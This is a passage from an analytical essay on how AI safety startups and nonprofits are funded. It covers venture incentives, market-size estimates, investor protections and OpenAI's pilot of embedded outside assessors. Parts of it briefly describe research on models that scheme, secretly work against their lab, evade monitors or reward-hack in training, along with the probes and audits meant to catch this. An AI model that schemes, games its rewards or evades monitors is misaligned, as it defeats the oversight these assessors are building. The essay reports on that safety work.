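Funding in New Market Pitch's list slightly more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, if May is counted in both years and Gray Swan's round is added to 2026. New Market Pitch reports a more than fourfold rise, from $96 million to $439 million, but its 2025 figure stops at April, although the text says it runs through May. The list shows three more rounds in May 2025, worth $118.5 million in total, most of it for LMArena.

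The money is also going to very few companies. LMArena, Goodfire and WitnessAI received 81.5% of the early 2026 total. In 2025, Airia, an AI security and governance company, received $100 million from its own co-founder, so that investment is only weak evidence that outside investors want to back this kind of work.

Revenue is the hardest of the three to find. The table uses Gartner's figures for securing AI, with 2025 calculated from its reported growth of 83%. They include sales by large security and software companies. Among the ten companies above, LMArena said in January 2026 that its evaluation business was earning about $30 million a year. Alice earns more, but part of its revenue comes from its older business. It would take 28 companies of Alice's size to account for the $2.8 billion total, so established vendors probably collect much of it. Gartner expects those vendors to keep their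 lead in governance software and in gateways, which route a company's requests to AI models. Startups are mostly entering the other two named categories, which are worth $941 million this year, a third of the total.

In 2025, Protect AI sold for around $500 million, according to widespread reports cited by Software Strategies Blog (2026), and Check Point paid about $190 million in cash for Lakera. Security companies bought at least seven similar startups that year, so the true total is higher. Nearly all of the $980 million for 2026 is the price Dynatrace agreed to pay for Arize. The $5 billion sale that OpenAI discussed with Goodfire would have been five times that total, so a single sale could change the figure drastically.

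Software Strategies Blog also cites a total of $96 billion in cybersecurity deals in 2025. That total covers security companies of all kinds, and the two known prices for AI startups add up to 0.7% of it.

### An estimate from the bottom up

Another way to estimate the market is to multiply what businesses spend on AI by the share that goes to reducing risk. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending would go to risk and compliance over the following decade, based on comparisons with finance and cybersecurity. He was about to start a company in this market when he wrote it.

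Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. Menlo surveyed about 500 decision-makers at large American businesses and combined their answers with its own market model. It has invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic, so it has an interest in a high estimate. If 5% to 9% of the $37 billion went to risk and compliance, the market for safety tools was worth $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion in 2025.

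Other spending figures give very different answers. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025 that the trade press calls "the AI market", from Menlo's $37 billion to a Gartner forecast of $1.478 trillion. Each is reasonable for what it covers. For 2026, Gartner forecast in July that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms, while IDC's *AI Is Ready. Enterprises Are Not. Vendors Need to Fix It* (2026) projects $409 billion of IT spending on AI. Gartner's November forecast for 2027 implies about $2.7 trillion of AI spending of every kind in 2026.

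The table applies three percentages to each figure. The lowest, 2%, is roughly what Dell'Oro's forecast for 2030 implies. Dell'Oro expects businesses to spend up to $400 billion on AI that year.

| Spending on AI | At 2% | At 5% | At 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2025: $37 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Gartner, models and platforms, 2026: $64 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
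| IDC, 2026: $409 billion | $8.2 billion | $20.5 billion | $36.8 billion |
| Gartner, all AI spending, 2026: $2.7 trillion | $54 billion | $135 billion | $243 billion |

The largest estimate is more than 300 times the smallest. The choice of spending figure can change the result by a factor of 73, compared with at most 4.5 for the choice of percentage. The spending figure is therefore the first thing to ask about in an estimate of this kind.

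The $2.7 trillion is the wrong figure to use here because more than half of it is infrastructure, much of it servers for cloud companies, which don't buy another guardrail each time they buy a server. Menlo's figure is much closer to what a guardrail vendor's customers spend. Gartner's estimate for securing AI in 2025 is about 4% of Menlo's figure, slightly below Ho's range.

His guess could still be right, because risk and compliance includes a lot of work that no vendor sells. Suppose the invented bank spends $10 million a year on AI and 6% of that, $600,000, on reducing its risks. If $450,000 goes to the bank's own staff and lawyers, vendors receive $150,000, or 1.5% of its AI spending. At that rate, vendors would receive only about $560 million of Menlo's $37 billion.

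British figures allow a rough check on Ho's range. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the AI sector's gross value added at £11.8 billion. DSIT's figure for assurance is 8.6% of that, and its figure for specialist firms is 3.1%. These percentages match Ho's range, but this may be luck because the two British studies count firms differently. The difference between the percentages again shows how much the estimate depends on whether AI developers' own assurance work is counted.

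### Startup money and donations

*AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* put yearly funding for AI safety in about early 2024 at $250 million, compared with $67 billion for AI development. Most of the safety funding presumably came from donors. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include a lot of spending on reliability, security and monitoring, and the reply conceded the point.

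Startups raised nearly three times that $250 million in 2025, but most of the money went to companies that protect businesses from attacks, leaks and embarrassing answers. A safety researcher would more readily recognise safety work in studies of what happens inside models, whether they deceive people, and whether they could do serious damage. In 2025, Goodfire's Series A and Irregular's round fit that description and totalled $130 million, or 19% of the money raised. In 2026, Goodfire's Series B, Resect AI's round and, on a looser definition, Gray Swan's round totalled $215 million, or 33%. Including Alice would raise the 2026 share to 54%.

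Even $215 million overstates what investors pay for safety research, because it also has to cover sales staff, Gray Swan's guardrail for businesses, and projects such as Goodfire's search for signs of Alzheimer's disease. If half went to these other uses, about $108 million would be left for research. A startup usually spends a round over two or more years, whereas the $250 million is a yearly amount. Donations may also have grown since 2024. Investors now put more money than donors into companies described as AI safety companies, but donors probably still pay for more of the research.

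## What venture investors need, and how it changes the work

A venture fund usually makes most of its profit from a few very large exits, so its investors and a startup's founders can want different things from the same company. Suppose, ignoring fees, that a $200 million fund aims to return three times its money, or $600 million. If it owns 12% of a startup that sells for $300 million, it receives $36 million, or 6% of its goal. If the startup sells for $5 billion, that stake brings in the full $600 million.

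This makes the fund keen on gambles. A guaranteed $300 million sale is worth $36 million to it, while a 10% chance of a $5 billion sale and a 90% chance of nothing is worth $60 million on average. The gamble is better for the fund whenever the chance of the larger sale is above 6%, because the fund owns shares in enough other companies to survive a loss. A founder with 20% of the shares has only one company, so she would be giving up a guaranteed $60 million for a 90% chance of nothing. If she lost, the safety work would probably stop too.

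The table shows what a 12% stake would have brought at prices reported for real companies.

| Company | Price | 12% of the price | Share of the fund's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | $190 million | $23 million | 4% |
| Robust Intelligence | $400 million | $48 million | 8% |
| Protect AI | $500 million | $60 million | 10% |
| Arize | $915 million | $110 million | 18% |
| Goodfire (turned down) | $5 billion | $600 million | 100% |

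A fund that owned 12% of each of the four companies that agreed to sell would have received about $241 million in total, or 40% of its goal. These sales are among the best results that startups in this market have had.

Goodfire's numbers nearly match the example. At the price The Information reported, the 12% stake that its Series B investors bought for $150 million would have been worth at least $600 million within months. An investor hoping for a $20 billion exit would still have wanted to refuse that price.

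A company that tests models for a few labs and governments might have $10 million in annual revenue, $2 million in profit and almost no growth. Its founders could run it happily for decades. But even at eight times revenue, roughly what investors paid for Alice, it would sell for $80 million and bring the fund $9.6 million. If it paid out all its profit instead, the fund would get $240,000 a year. To be worth $5 billion at the same multiple, the company would need $625 million in annual revenue, 22% of what Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in 2026.

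Smaller funds can accept smaller exits. One investor in Fiddler began with a pledge of $35 million, according to Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler raises $30M Series C to power the control plane*. If a fund of that size owned 5% of a company that sold for $300 million, it would get back 43% of its money. The $200 million fund would get back 18%, even with its larger stake.

Donors also fund many projects in the hope of a few big successes. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that most of the fund's early-stage grants will achieve little and that an occasional "home run" will justify the rest. But a donor can count a testing method that every lab adopts as a home run even if it's free, while a venture fund can do so only if somebody pays for it.

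### Four predictions and the cases

If investors need exits of this size, safety companies will probably face pressure to enter larger markets, sell products that also make AI more capable, move fast and keep their methods secret. The companies described so far fit some of these predictions much better than others.

The move to larger markets is the easiest change to find. Gray Swan's investors value its work for labs mainly as a way to reach other businesses, and Apollo plans to adapt Watcher for a broader market. But Irregular raised $80 million to measure dangerous capabilities, a service few customers outside labs and governments need. Goodfire also narrowed its market for a while, when it retired a tool meant for any developer and began working closely with a few partners. And Robust Intelligence switched to language models because its existing customers had stopped spending, which would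 have forced even a company without investors to change.

Safety startups are drawn towards capability work because customers have larger budgets for it. In 2025 companies spent about 25 times as much on generative AI as on securing AI, going by Menlo's and Gartner's figures. A product that makes a model more useful can compete for the larger budget. Conjecture ended up offering businesses more "efficiency and productivity", and Haize was building agents by the time it was sold. Goodfire's disputed training methods also fit this pattern, although its founders had the idea before the largest funding round. Lakera, Gray Swan and AIUC are exceptions, since all three raised money for products that test or restrict AI.

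Luthien's first reason for becoming a company was speed. It said grant cycles were slower than the market it wanted to influence, and it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to approve its charitable status. The accelerator it had joined, a short training and funding programme for startups, also accepted only for-profit companies. Conjecture is the clearest example of a company that moved slowly despite having investors from the start. Its main product was still in alpha testing more than two and a half years later. It is hard to know whether haste has made any company's work worse, because companies don't report which tests they skipped.

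The prediction about secrecy fits the evidence least well. In September 2026, eight months after it announced its new form, Apollo Research published a framework for how outside assessors should work inside labs. Goodfire publishes research that competitors can use, Haize gave away its library for building judges, and Lakera published a detailed study of its own game. Conjecture was the most secretive of these companies, but it was worried about spreading dangerous knowledge, not about competitors.

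The information these companies withhold is mostly commercial. Few publish their revenue, and neither Gray Swan nor Apollo has disclosed its monitoring product's false-alarm rate. Customers also require some secrecy. OpenAI has publication rules for the two companies and two nonprofits that serve as assessors in its pilot, so having no investors doesn't exempt a nonprofit from these limits.

### The case for starting a company anyway

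BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has published an essay that makes one of the fullest arguments for safety startups. It concedes that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that seeking profit can push a company towards capability work, secrecy and cutting corners. It still recommends startups because they can raise more money than nonprofits, offer staff a share of the company, and put safety tools directly into the systems that businesses use.

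BlueDot compares AI to card payments. A purchase passes through a shop's card reader, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and each can catch fraud. An AI agent's action can also pass through several companies' software, so putting every safeguard inside the frontier labs makes little sense. BlueDot adds that once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require it.

BlueDot cites an estimate that about $190 billion of venture capital went into AI in 2025. Startups selling safety and security tools raised roughly $690 million that year, less than 0.4% of the total. Investors could afford to put in more, but the arithmetic above gives them a reason not to, which weakens the argument about money.

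BlueDot's best argument is that a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product, whereas researchers who live on grants can spend years on the wrong problem as long as they keep persuading grantmakers. This feedback is useful to a company selling a filter for leaked passwords, but much less useful to one selling a test for models that deceive their developers, because most of the people at risk aren't customers, and a customer whose model passes can't easily tell whether the test works.

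BlueDot also argues that companies fail visibly, so others can learn from them. Bankruptcies are visible, but many startups in this market were sold quietly instead. Apple never announced its deal with WhyLabs, and Beacon didn't disclose what it paid for Haize. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a sale was a success or a rescue.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that people board planes without worrying because of decades of safety work, and that a $300 billion cybersecurity industry made the internet economy possible. These are good examples of safety helping an industry grow, but aviation is weak evidence for what a market can do alone, because governments also certify aircraft, investigate crashes and ground unsafe planes. Ralston thinks profit is unlikely to solve some of the worst dangers, including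 misaligned AI and permanent authoritarian surveillance, and he wants public money and international cooperation for those.

Other supporters say that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a safety startup's accidental contributions to capability hardly matter. Critics reply that unreliability is one of the few things slowing AI's spread, and that a company that fixes hallucinations may remove that obstacle. Supporters answer that money and national rivalry would keep the race going anyway.

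A more practical objection is that customers may not pay for the safer product. The founders can then change it to something customers want, perhaps something that speeds AI up. Otherwise they may have to lay off their staff and tell investors, who are often friends and family, that the money is gone. Founders facing that choice can easily believe that the new product is still good for safety. BlueDot replies that drifting away from a bad original plan can be an improvement, which is true, but a plan that fails commercially can still be a good one.

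Much of this disagreement is about facts. BlueDot treats the claim that safety products sell as a hypothesis that founders can test. So far, protection from attacks and leaks has sold much better than research on scheming. BlueDot's argument also assumes that companies add people and money to the field. Goodfire's venture capital probably did, but Apollo and Elicit took over staff and research that donors had already paid for. It's still unclear whether tools built for today's models will work on much more capable ones, and how much making products safer speeds up the use of AI. Answering these questions wouldn't settle how much extra speed is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

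### Investors who choose companies for safety

Ralston also runs the Safe AI Fund, or SAIF, which has invested in Apollo and AIUC. Its other investments include Lucid Computing, which verifies where in the world an AI model is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which protects small businesses from cyberattacks. He told TechCrunch that he defines safe AI "very broadly", according to a summary of the article *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*. The definition covers tools for forecasting and business negotiation but not fully autonomous weapons.

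SAIF invests $100,000 at a time through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), as McKay explains in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. A $10 million cap limits the valuation used to calculate SAIF's stake, so the fund gets about 1% of the company, or more if the valuation is lower.

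SAIF's share shrinks as larger funds join, because each round creates new shares. If three later rounds each sell 20% of the company, a 1% stake becomes 0.51%. SAIF would still receive about $26 million from a $5 billion exit, but it would have almost no votes and far less than the 2% needed to sue a public benefit corporation's directors. The fund speeds up this dilution by introducing its companies to larger investors, a service listed in *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*.

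Juniper Ventures writes somewhat bigger cheques. One of its partners typically invests $500,000, according to NFX's *Investing Profile*. That would buy 5% of a company valued at $10 million, and the same three rounds would dilute the stake to 2.6%, which is still enough to sue. It would buy less than 1% of AIUC at its reported valuation of about $57 million.

Juniper launched its first fund in 2024 and has backed many of the companies in this market. Its investments include Goodfire and AIUC, according to *Juniper Ventures*, a page by the safety research training programme MATS, and Gray Swan and Haize, according to the investor directory Superscout. DNV reports that the first three investments from Juniper's second fund were in a company that verifies the identities of people and agents, a company that builds private AI systems, and Apollo. Of the three, only Apollo works mainly on the behaviour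 of dangerous models.

Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has an advantage over both because it can wait for a company that grows slowly. According to the company database Motherbase, it is "evergreen", meaning it has no fixed date by which to sell its shares and return the money. Hopohopo's *Metaplanet Overview* gives a range of $100,000 to $10 million per investment and a total of more than 150 startups by 2023.

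Even startups with patient investors need customers. In November 2026 Metaplanet co-led a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London startup whose AI searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. A separate, non-AI program checks each proof. One of the founders worked on safety at Google DeepMind, but the first paying customer is a cryptocurrency exchange (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Like the hypothetical bank, the exchange is paying to protect money from theft.

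Tallinn has also tried to influence the labs by investing in them. He invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board, and he led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes him as saying he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted. In 2023, after the labs he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, he concluded that his attempt to influence the labs through investment had failed. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of them.

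Tallinn has since defended the investment by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without him. He is probably right, but this also explains why he had so little influence. An investor can't put pressure on founders by threatening to withhold more money if they can easily get it elsewhere. Safety-minded investors are likely to have more influence over smaller companies, and most of it at the start, when founders are still choosing a board and writing the company's charter.

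### Protections, and what happened when people tested them

The directors of a public benefit corporation decide whether to put its mission first, and the form isn't permanent. Since 2020, Delaware has let holders of a simple majority of the voting shares convert the company back to an ordinary corporation, unless its charter requires a larger majority. Investors who together hold enough votes can therefore remove the mission's legal protection.

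The best-documented tests of protections against investor pressure took place at OpenAI, which is far larger than any safety startup but had much stronger protections. In November 2023 its nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive. It reinstated him days later, after pressure from investors and a threat of mass resignation by employees, according to ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash. Now What* (2025). The board had legal control, but it couldn't run the company without staff or money. Offering employees shares, which BlueDot counts as an advantage of startups, can make this problem worse by giving staff the same financial interest as investors.

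In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company dropped its limits on investors' profits and converted to a more traditional company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. After that, some investors might have been able to reclaim their money or earn 9% interest, McKay reported in *OpenAI Reverses Course on Corporate Structure, Will Keep Nonprofit Control*. Interest on the full amount would have been $594 million a year, and a cost that large makes a mission clause much harder to keep.

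The compromise of October 2025 removed the profit limits but left the nonprofit in control. It also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the agreement, cites testimony by Kolter that his safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. This is the best evidence so far that such a protection can work. The group also found no sign that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, has its own staff.

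Most safety startups can't count on similar help from public officials. The attorneys general could step in because they oversee nonprofits, and OpenAI had begun as one. A company like Conjecture, which started with investors and no nonprofit parent, has no charity for them to protect. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued over its change of direction, but Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* describes his lawsuit as unsuccessful. Customers or members of the public would probably find it even harder to enforce a startup's promises.

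Nobody has publicly tested Apollo's mission directors, and Luthien hasn't filled its equivalent seat. Conjecture's founders apparently held most of the votes, which could keep investors from taking over but wouldn't help the company sell Tactics. The buyer in a full sale can replace the board, so a mission seat helps then only if its holder can block the sale.

Avoiding venture capital protects an organization more completely, if it can find other funding. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, mostly from philanthropic funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is twice AIUC's seed round, and the funders received no shares. New projects usually get much less. Grants from EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, which might pay one researcher for a few months.

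Seldon Lab, the accelerator that Luthien joined, combines the two kinds of funding. Donors can invest in it through the charitable platform Manifund, and any profit goes back into their Manifund accounts rather than to them personally. This gives them less reason to push for a quick sale, although Seldon still has to find companies that later investors will want to fund.

A company can also fund itself from customer fees instead of venture capital. The hypothetical red-teaming company that sold experts' time, for example, made a profit with only 20 customers and could stay small as long as they kept paying. But if two of those customers were frontier labs that provided most of its revenue, it would depend on the companies it was testing instead of on investors.

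## For-profit and nonprofit safety research compared

OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026 placed two public benefit corporations, Apollo and Goodfire, and two nonprofits funded mainly by donations, METR and Transluce, inside the lab at the same time. The pilot is the best comparison available of how legal form and payment affect safety research, but it supports only limited conclusions because it covered just four organisations, each doing a different job.

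Legal form is easier to compare than payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR generally refuses payment from labs for its evaluations but accepts free computing credits. Apollo and Goodfire sell services to labs, but neither appears to have published what OpenAI pays it for this work, if anything. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside testers, so testers who work unpaid have usually chosen to.

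### Four assessments inside one lab

The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the work, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with the terms Apollo and Transluce have announced. METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

| | Apollo (company) | Goodfire (company) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Monitor and debug training runs | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests |
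| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Model internals | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's researchers | Probably OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public |
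| Right to publish | Two reports | Findings as the work proceeds | Under the pilot's general rules | One report, on released models only |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Details unclear | Details unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Goodfire differs most from the others. Its legal form can't be the reason, because Apollo is also a company and has promised two public reports. The organizations' tasks explain more of the difference. Someone who finds a fault in a training run needs to tell the people who can change the run. A judgement on whether OpenAI's safeguards work is also useful to outsiders deciding whether to trust the company.

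But a company's business can influence which task it takes on. Goodfire will use its own platform inside OpenAI, so the pilot is also a long demonstration for a very large potential customer. Transluce is not trying to make a sale like that. Payment may therefore matter mostly before the work starts, when an organisation decides what to offer a lab.

Transluce refused payment, but it still needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends and for any extra access. Apollo's terms are more favourable in one respect, because they explicitly rule out redactions made only because a finding looks bad. OpenAI's restrictions protect its secrets, and it would probably impose them on any outsider, paid or not.

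METR seems to have the most freedom to choose what to look for. Within the training run that OpenAI selected, it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Part of its task is to find failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed, and a fixed list of questions would be a poor way to do that. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

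All four assessors work under OpenAI's rules on when they can publish. In September, OpenAI announced seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives it time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it also lets OpenAI announce the fix on the same day the problem is published.

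### Less access than Altman promised

Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. When OpenAI announced the pilot two months later, it described the pilot as meeting commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the accord, but that OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI did it voluntarily and he considers the four assessors good choices. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

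Limited access to employees is one of the main complaints. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. Von Arx, the critic from Nightingale, said interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a hypothetical case, an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap, subject to redactions. If the records are incomplete and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, without saying what, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

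OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance for frontier models, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in checking safety claims. This is a fair defence of a narrow assessment, but it doesn't show that assessors have access like an employee's.

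Before the pilot, Apollo Research set out its own standard in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that a lab state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove each one, much as auditors do in other dangerous industries. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions. In the pilot, which follows part of this design, Apollo will test four claims, beginning with whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining their controls.

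The scope of Apollo's safety pilot with OpenAI is much narrower than Apollo wanted. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo has said the terms don't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale doubt that Apollo can reach a definitive result.

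Even a narrow assessment could disprove OpenAI's first claim by finding one clear case of training that rewards a model for evading its monitors. But finding no such case would be weak evidence that the claim is true. If Apollo could examine only one stage of a hypothetical training process with ten equally risky stages, it would miss a fault confined to a single stage at least 90% of the time.

Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument. It wrote in September that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators with the same access as employees, and said in the same essay that it was taking steps to become such an evaluator. Transluce, which is not being paid for the pilot, describes similar limits, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain Apollo's complaint.

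### Criticising a lab that pays

Apollo Research's complaint is some evidence that a company can criticise a lab it works for. Apollo's contract with OpenAI helps because it includes what Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let the company publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

 

So far, Apollo has criticised the access OpenAI gives it but not OpenAI's models. Its reports will be a better test of its willingness to criticise OpenAI, because an embarrassing finding could harm the company more than a dispute over access terms.

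METR has published criticism of OpenAI without payment from the company. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open gpt-oss models for dangerous capabilities and listed which of METR's recommendations OpenAI had carried out. OpenAI had fully adopted five of the six most urgent recommendations, but only eight of the 17 overall. The sixth urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. METR counted it as only partly addressed because OpenAI hadn't shared its risk thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

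A list like this shows readers what the lab did with the advice, and it would be just as useful from a company. A company might hesitate to publish one, since the lab could take its next contract elsewhere. But a nonprofit also needs the lab's permission to study unreleased models. If OpenAI shut out METR and Apollo, both would lose that access, and Apollo would also lose any fees. Refusing payment stops a lab from using fees to pressure its critics, but the lab can still threaten to withhold access.

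Studying several labs at once reduces the remaining pressure. METR's risk report in early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any company that withdrew would have stood out. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Any assessor, for-profit or nonprofit, could negotiate the right to make such a statement.

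### Pay, hiring and growth

A startup can offer its staff shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have. For example, a hypothetical employee with 0.1% of Goodfire held $1.25 million on paper at the company's February valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information reported that OpenAI discussed a price of more than $5 billion with Goodfire, which would have made the same stake worth over $5 million. A nonprofit could match the employee's salary, but probably not the value of the shares.

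Employees who own shares in a for-profit safety startup have a personal financial reason to care what a large customer thinks of the company. A nonprofit researcher may hope to work at a lab one day, which is also a conflict of interest, but she doesn't lose money when the lab is unhappy with her report.

Apollo's experience suggests that a nonprofit can hire well without offering equity. Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had added five full-time employees in six months, that its first-choice candidates had accepted every offer, and that applicants were becoming more senior. Its remaining problem was funding, as it was still looking for donors who would commit seven figures a year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

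In May 2026, four months after it became a company, Apollo Research had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten by the end of the year. It said it was also about to open an office in Washington. Venture capital probably made this expansion easier, but demand for its work was growing too. Nonprofits can also raise large sums. FAR.AI raised $30 million, though Goodfire, a for-profit, has raised nearly seven times as much.

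A company has to grow larger than a nonprofit to do the same amount of research, because it may need most of its staff for the product. This matters less if the product is itself useful for safety or if investors pay for the extra staff.

### A few donors or a few customers

Both for-profits and nonprofits can depend on very few sources of income. The hypothetical red-teaming startup would lose 30% of its revenue if one lab left, and a nonprofit with four equal donors would lose 25% if one stopped giving. Ought had about four donors when the Future Fund collapsed.

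A lab that pays for a safety test has an obvious interest in the result. Most donors don't, but they have opinions about which research matters, and a nonprofit can lose its funding when those opinions change, even if its work is good. A company with paying customers could ignore donors' preferences.

Some donors have a stake in the labs. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI together gave Transluce 38% of its 2025 revenue. They gave as individuals, so their employers can't simply cancel the money, but much of their wealth may be in their employers' shares. A report that badly damaged a lab could therefore make Transluce's donors poorer, and a fall in AI share prices could reduce many of their donations at once.

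Nonprofits are protected from acquisition regardless of who funds them. A lab can't buy METR or Transluce as OpenAI bought Promptfoo, because neither has shares to sell. But a lab can still hire their staff, and a nonprofit can turn itself into a company, as Apollo did.

### What Goodfire and Transluce give away

Goodfire, a for-profit company, and Transluce, a nonprofit, both publish research. In September 2026, 18 Goodfire researchers published a paper on reward hacking, which is cheating to earn a reward in training without doing the task properly. They found a signal inside models that accompanies this behaviour and built probes to detect the behaviour as it happens. Anyone can read the paper, including OpenAI and Goodfire's competitors.

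Goodfire and Transluce differ more in their tools. Goodfire sells Silico and has withdrawn its free demo. Transluce's main product is Docent, which helps people analyse what AI agents have done. Transluce commits to building open and accessible tools, and Docent has public documentation and a community of users. Docent overlaps with Apollo's Watcher Analyze, so a nonprofit's tool can take customers from a safety startup, much as the labs' free tools can.

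Transluce also chooses some subjects that customers might not. It investigates incidents and studies child safety, manipulation and agents that go out of control. Goodfire studies some subjects that businesses will pay for, such as Alzheimer's disease and customers' personal data. But its essay on neurons had no obvious buyer either, so the two differ only in degree.

Some of Goodfire's research depends on what nonprofits release, such as Ai2's training data. A lab might have let Goodfire trace unwanted behaviour in a closed model, but outsiders couldn't have repeated that work.

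### Research without a buyer

Some research has no buyer because everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not. One example is Apollo's research on whether longer training tasks make scheming worse. If Apollo publishes the answer, every lab can use it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a study costs $2 million and would save each of five labs $600,000. The labs would save $3 million in total, so the study is worth doing, but no single lab would spend $2 million to save $600,000. Each would prefer the others to pay. A lab could commission the study and keep the answer secret, but then the other four would get nothing.

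Labs sometimes share the cost of work on threats to their current products, as when four of them sponsored Gray Swan's largest contest. It is harder to get competitors to jointly fund research on models that don't exist yet, especially if the findings might be a reason to slow down.

Other research has no buyer because it concerns harm to people outside the customer's business. Apollo's governance team has written about the risks of labs using their most advanced models internally, before the public or regulators know much about them. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that these risks can fall on outsiders, since Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test or its safeguards.

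In another invented example, a study costs $1 million and would lower the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. The disaster would cause $500 billion of damage, but the lab responsible would lose only $5 billion before it went bankrupt. The study is worth $50 million to society and $500,000 to the lab. The lab would turn it down, even though its benefit to society is 50 times its cost. Making labs pay for more of the damage would help, but a bankrupt lab can't pay for all of it.

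A company can use its other revenue to fund research that no customer ordered. Apollo is trying something like this, with product, research and governance teams in one company. Such research can also pay for itself indirectly, because it is excellent advertising for a startup. Cammarata's essay interested Altman, for example, and good papers help to attract staff.

A startup that publishes research as advertising benefits most from papers that people notice, but some useful safety research is dull or unwelcome. A careful replication may attract no customers, and a competitor that skips such work can charge less or hire more salespeople. Few safety startups have profits to spend on public research, so their investors usually pay for it and may stop if sales disappoint.

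Apollo still relies partly on donations. Governments could fund more safety research, because they represent the people who would be harmed. Apollo opened its Washington office in response to growing interest from the US government, but that interest hasn't yet led to a budget. Until governments or labs pay for it, much of this research will depend on donors, even when a company does it.
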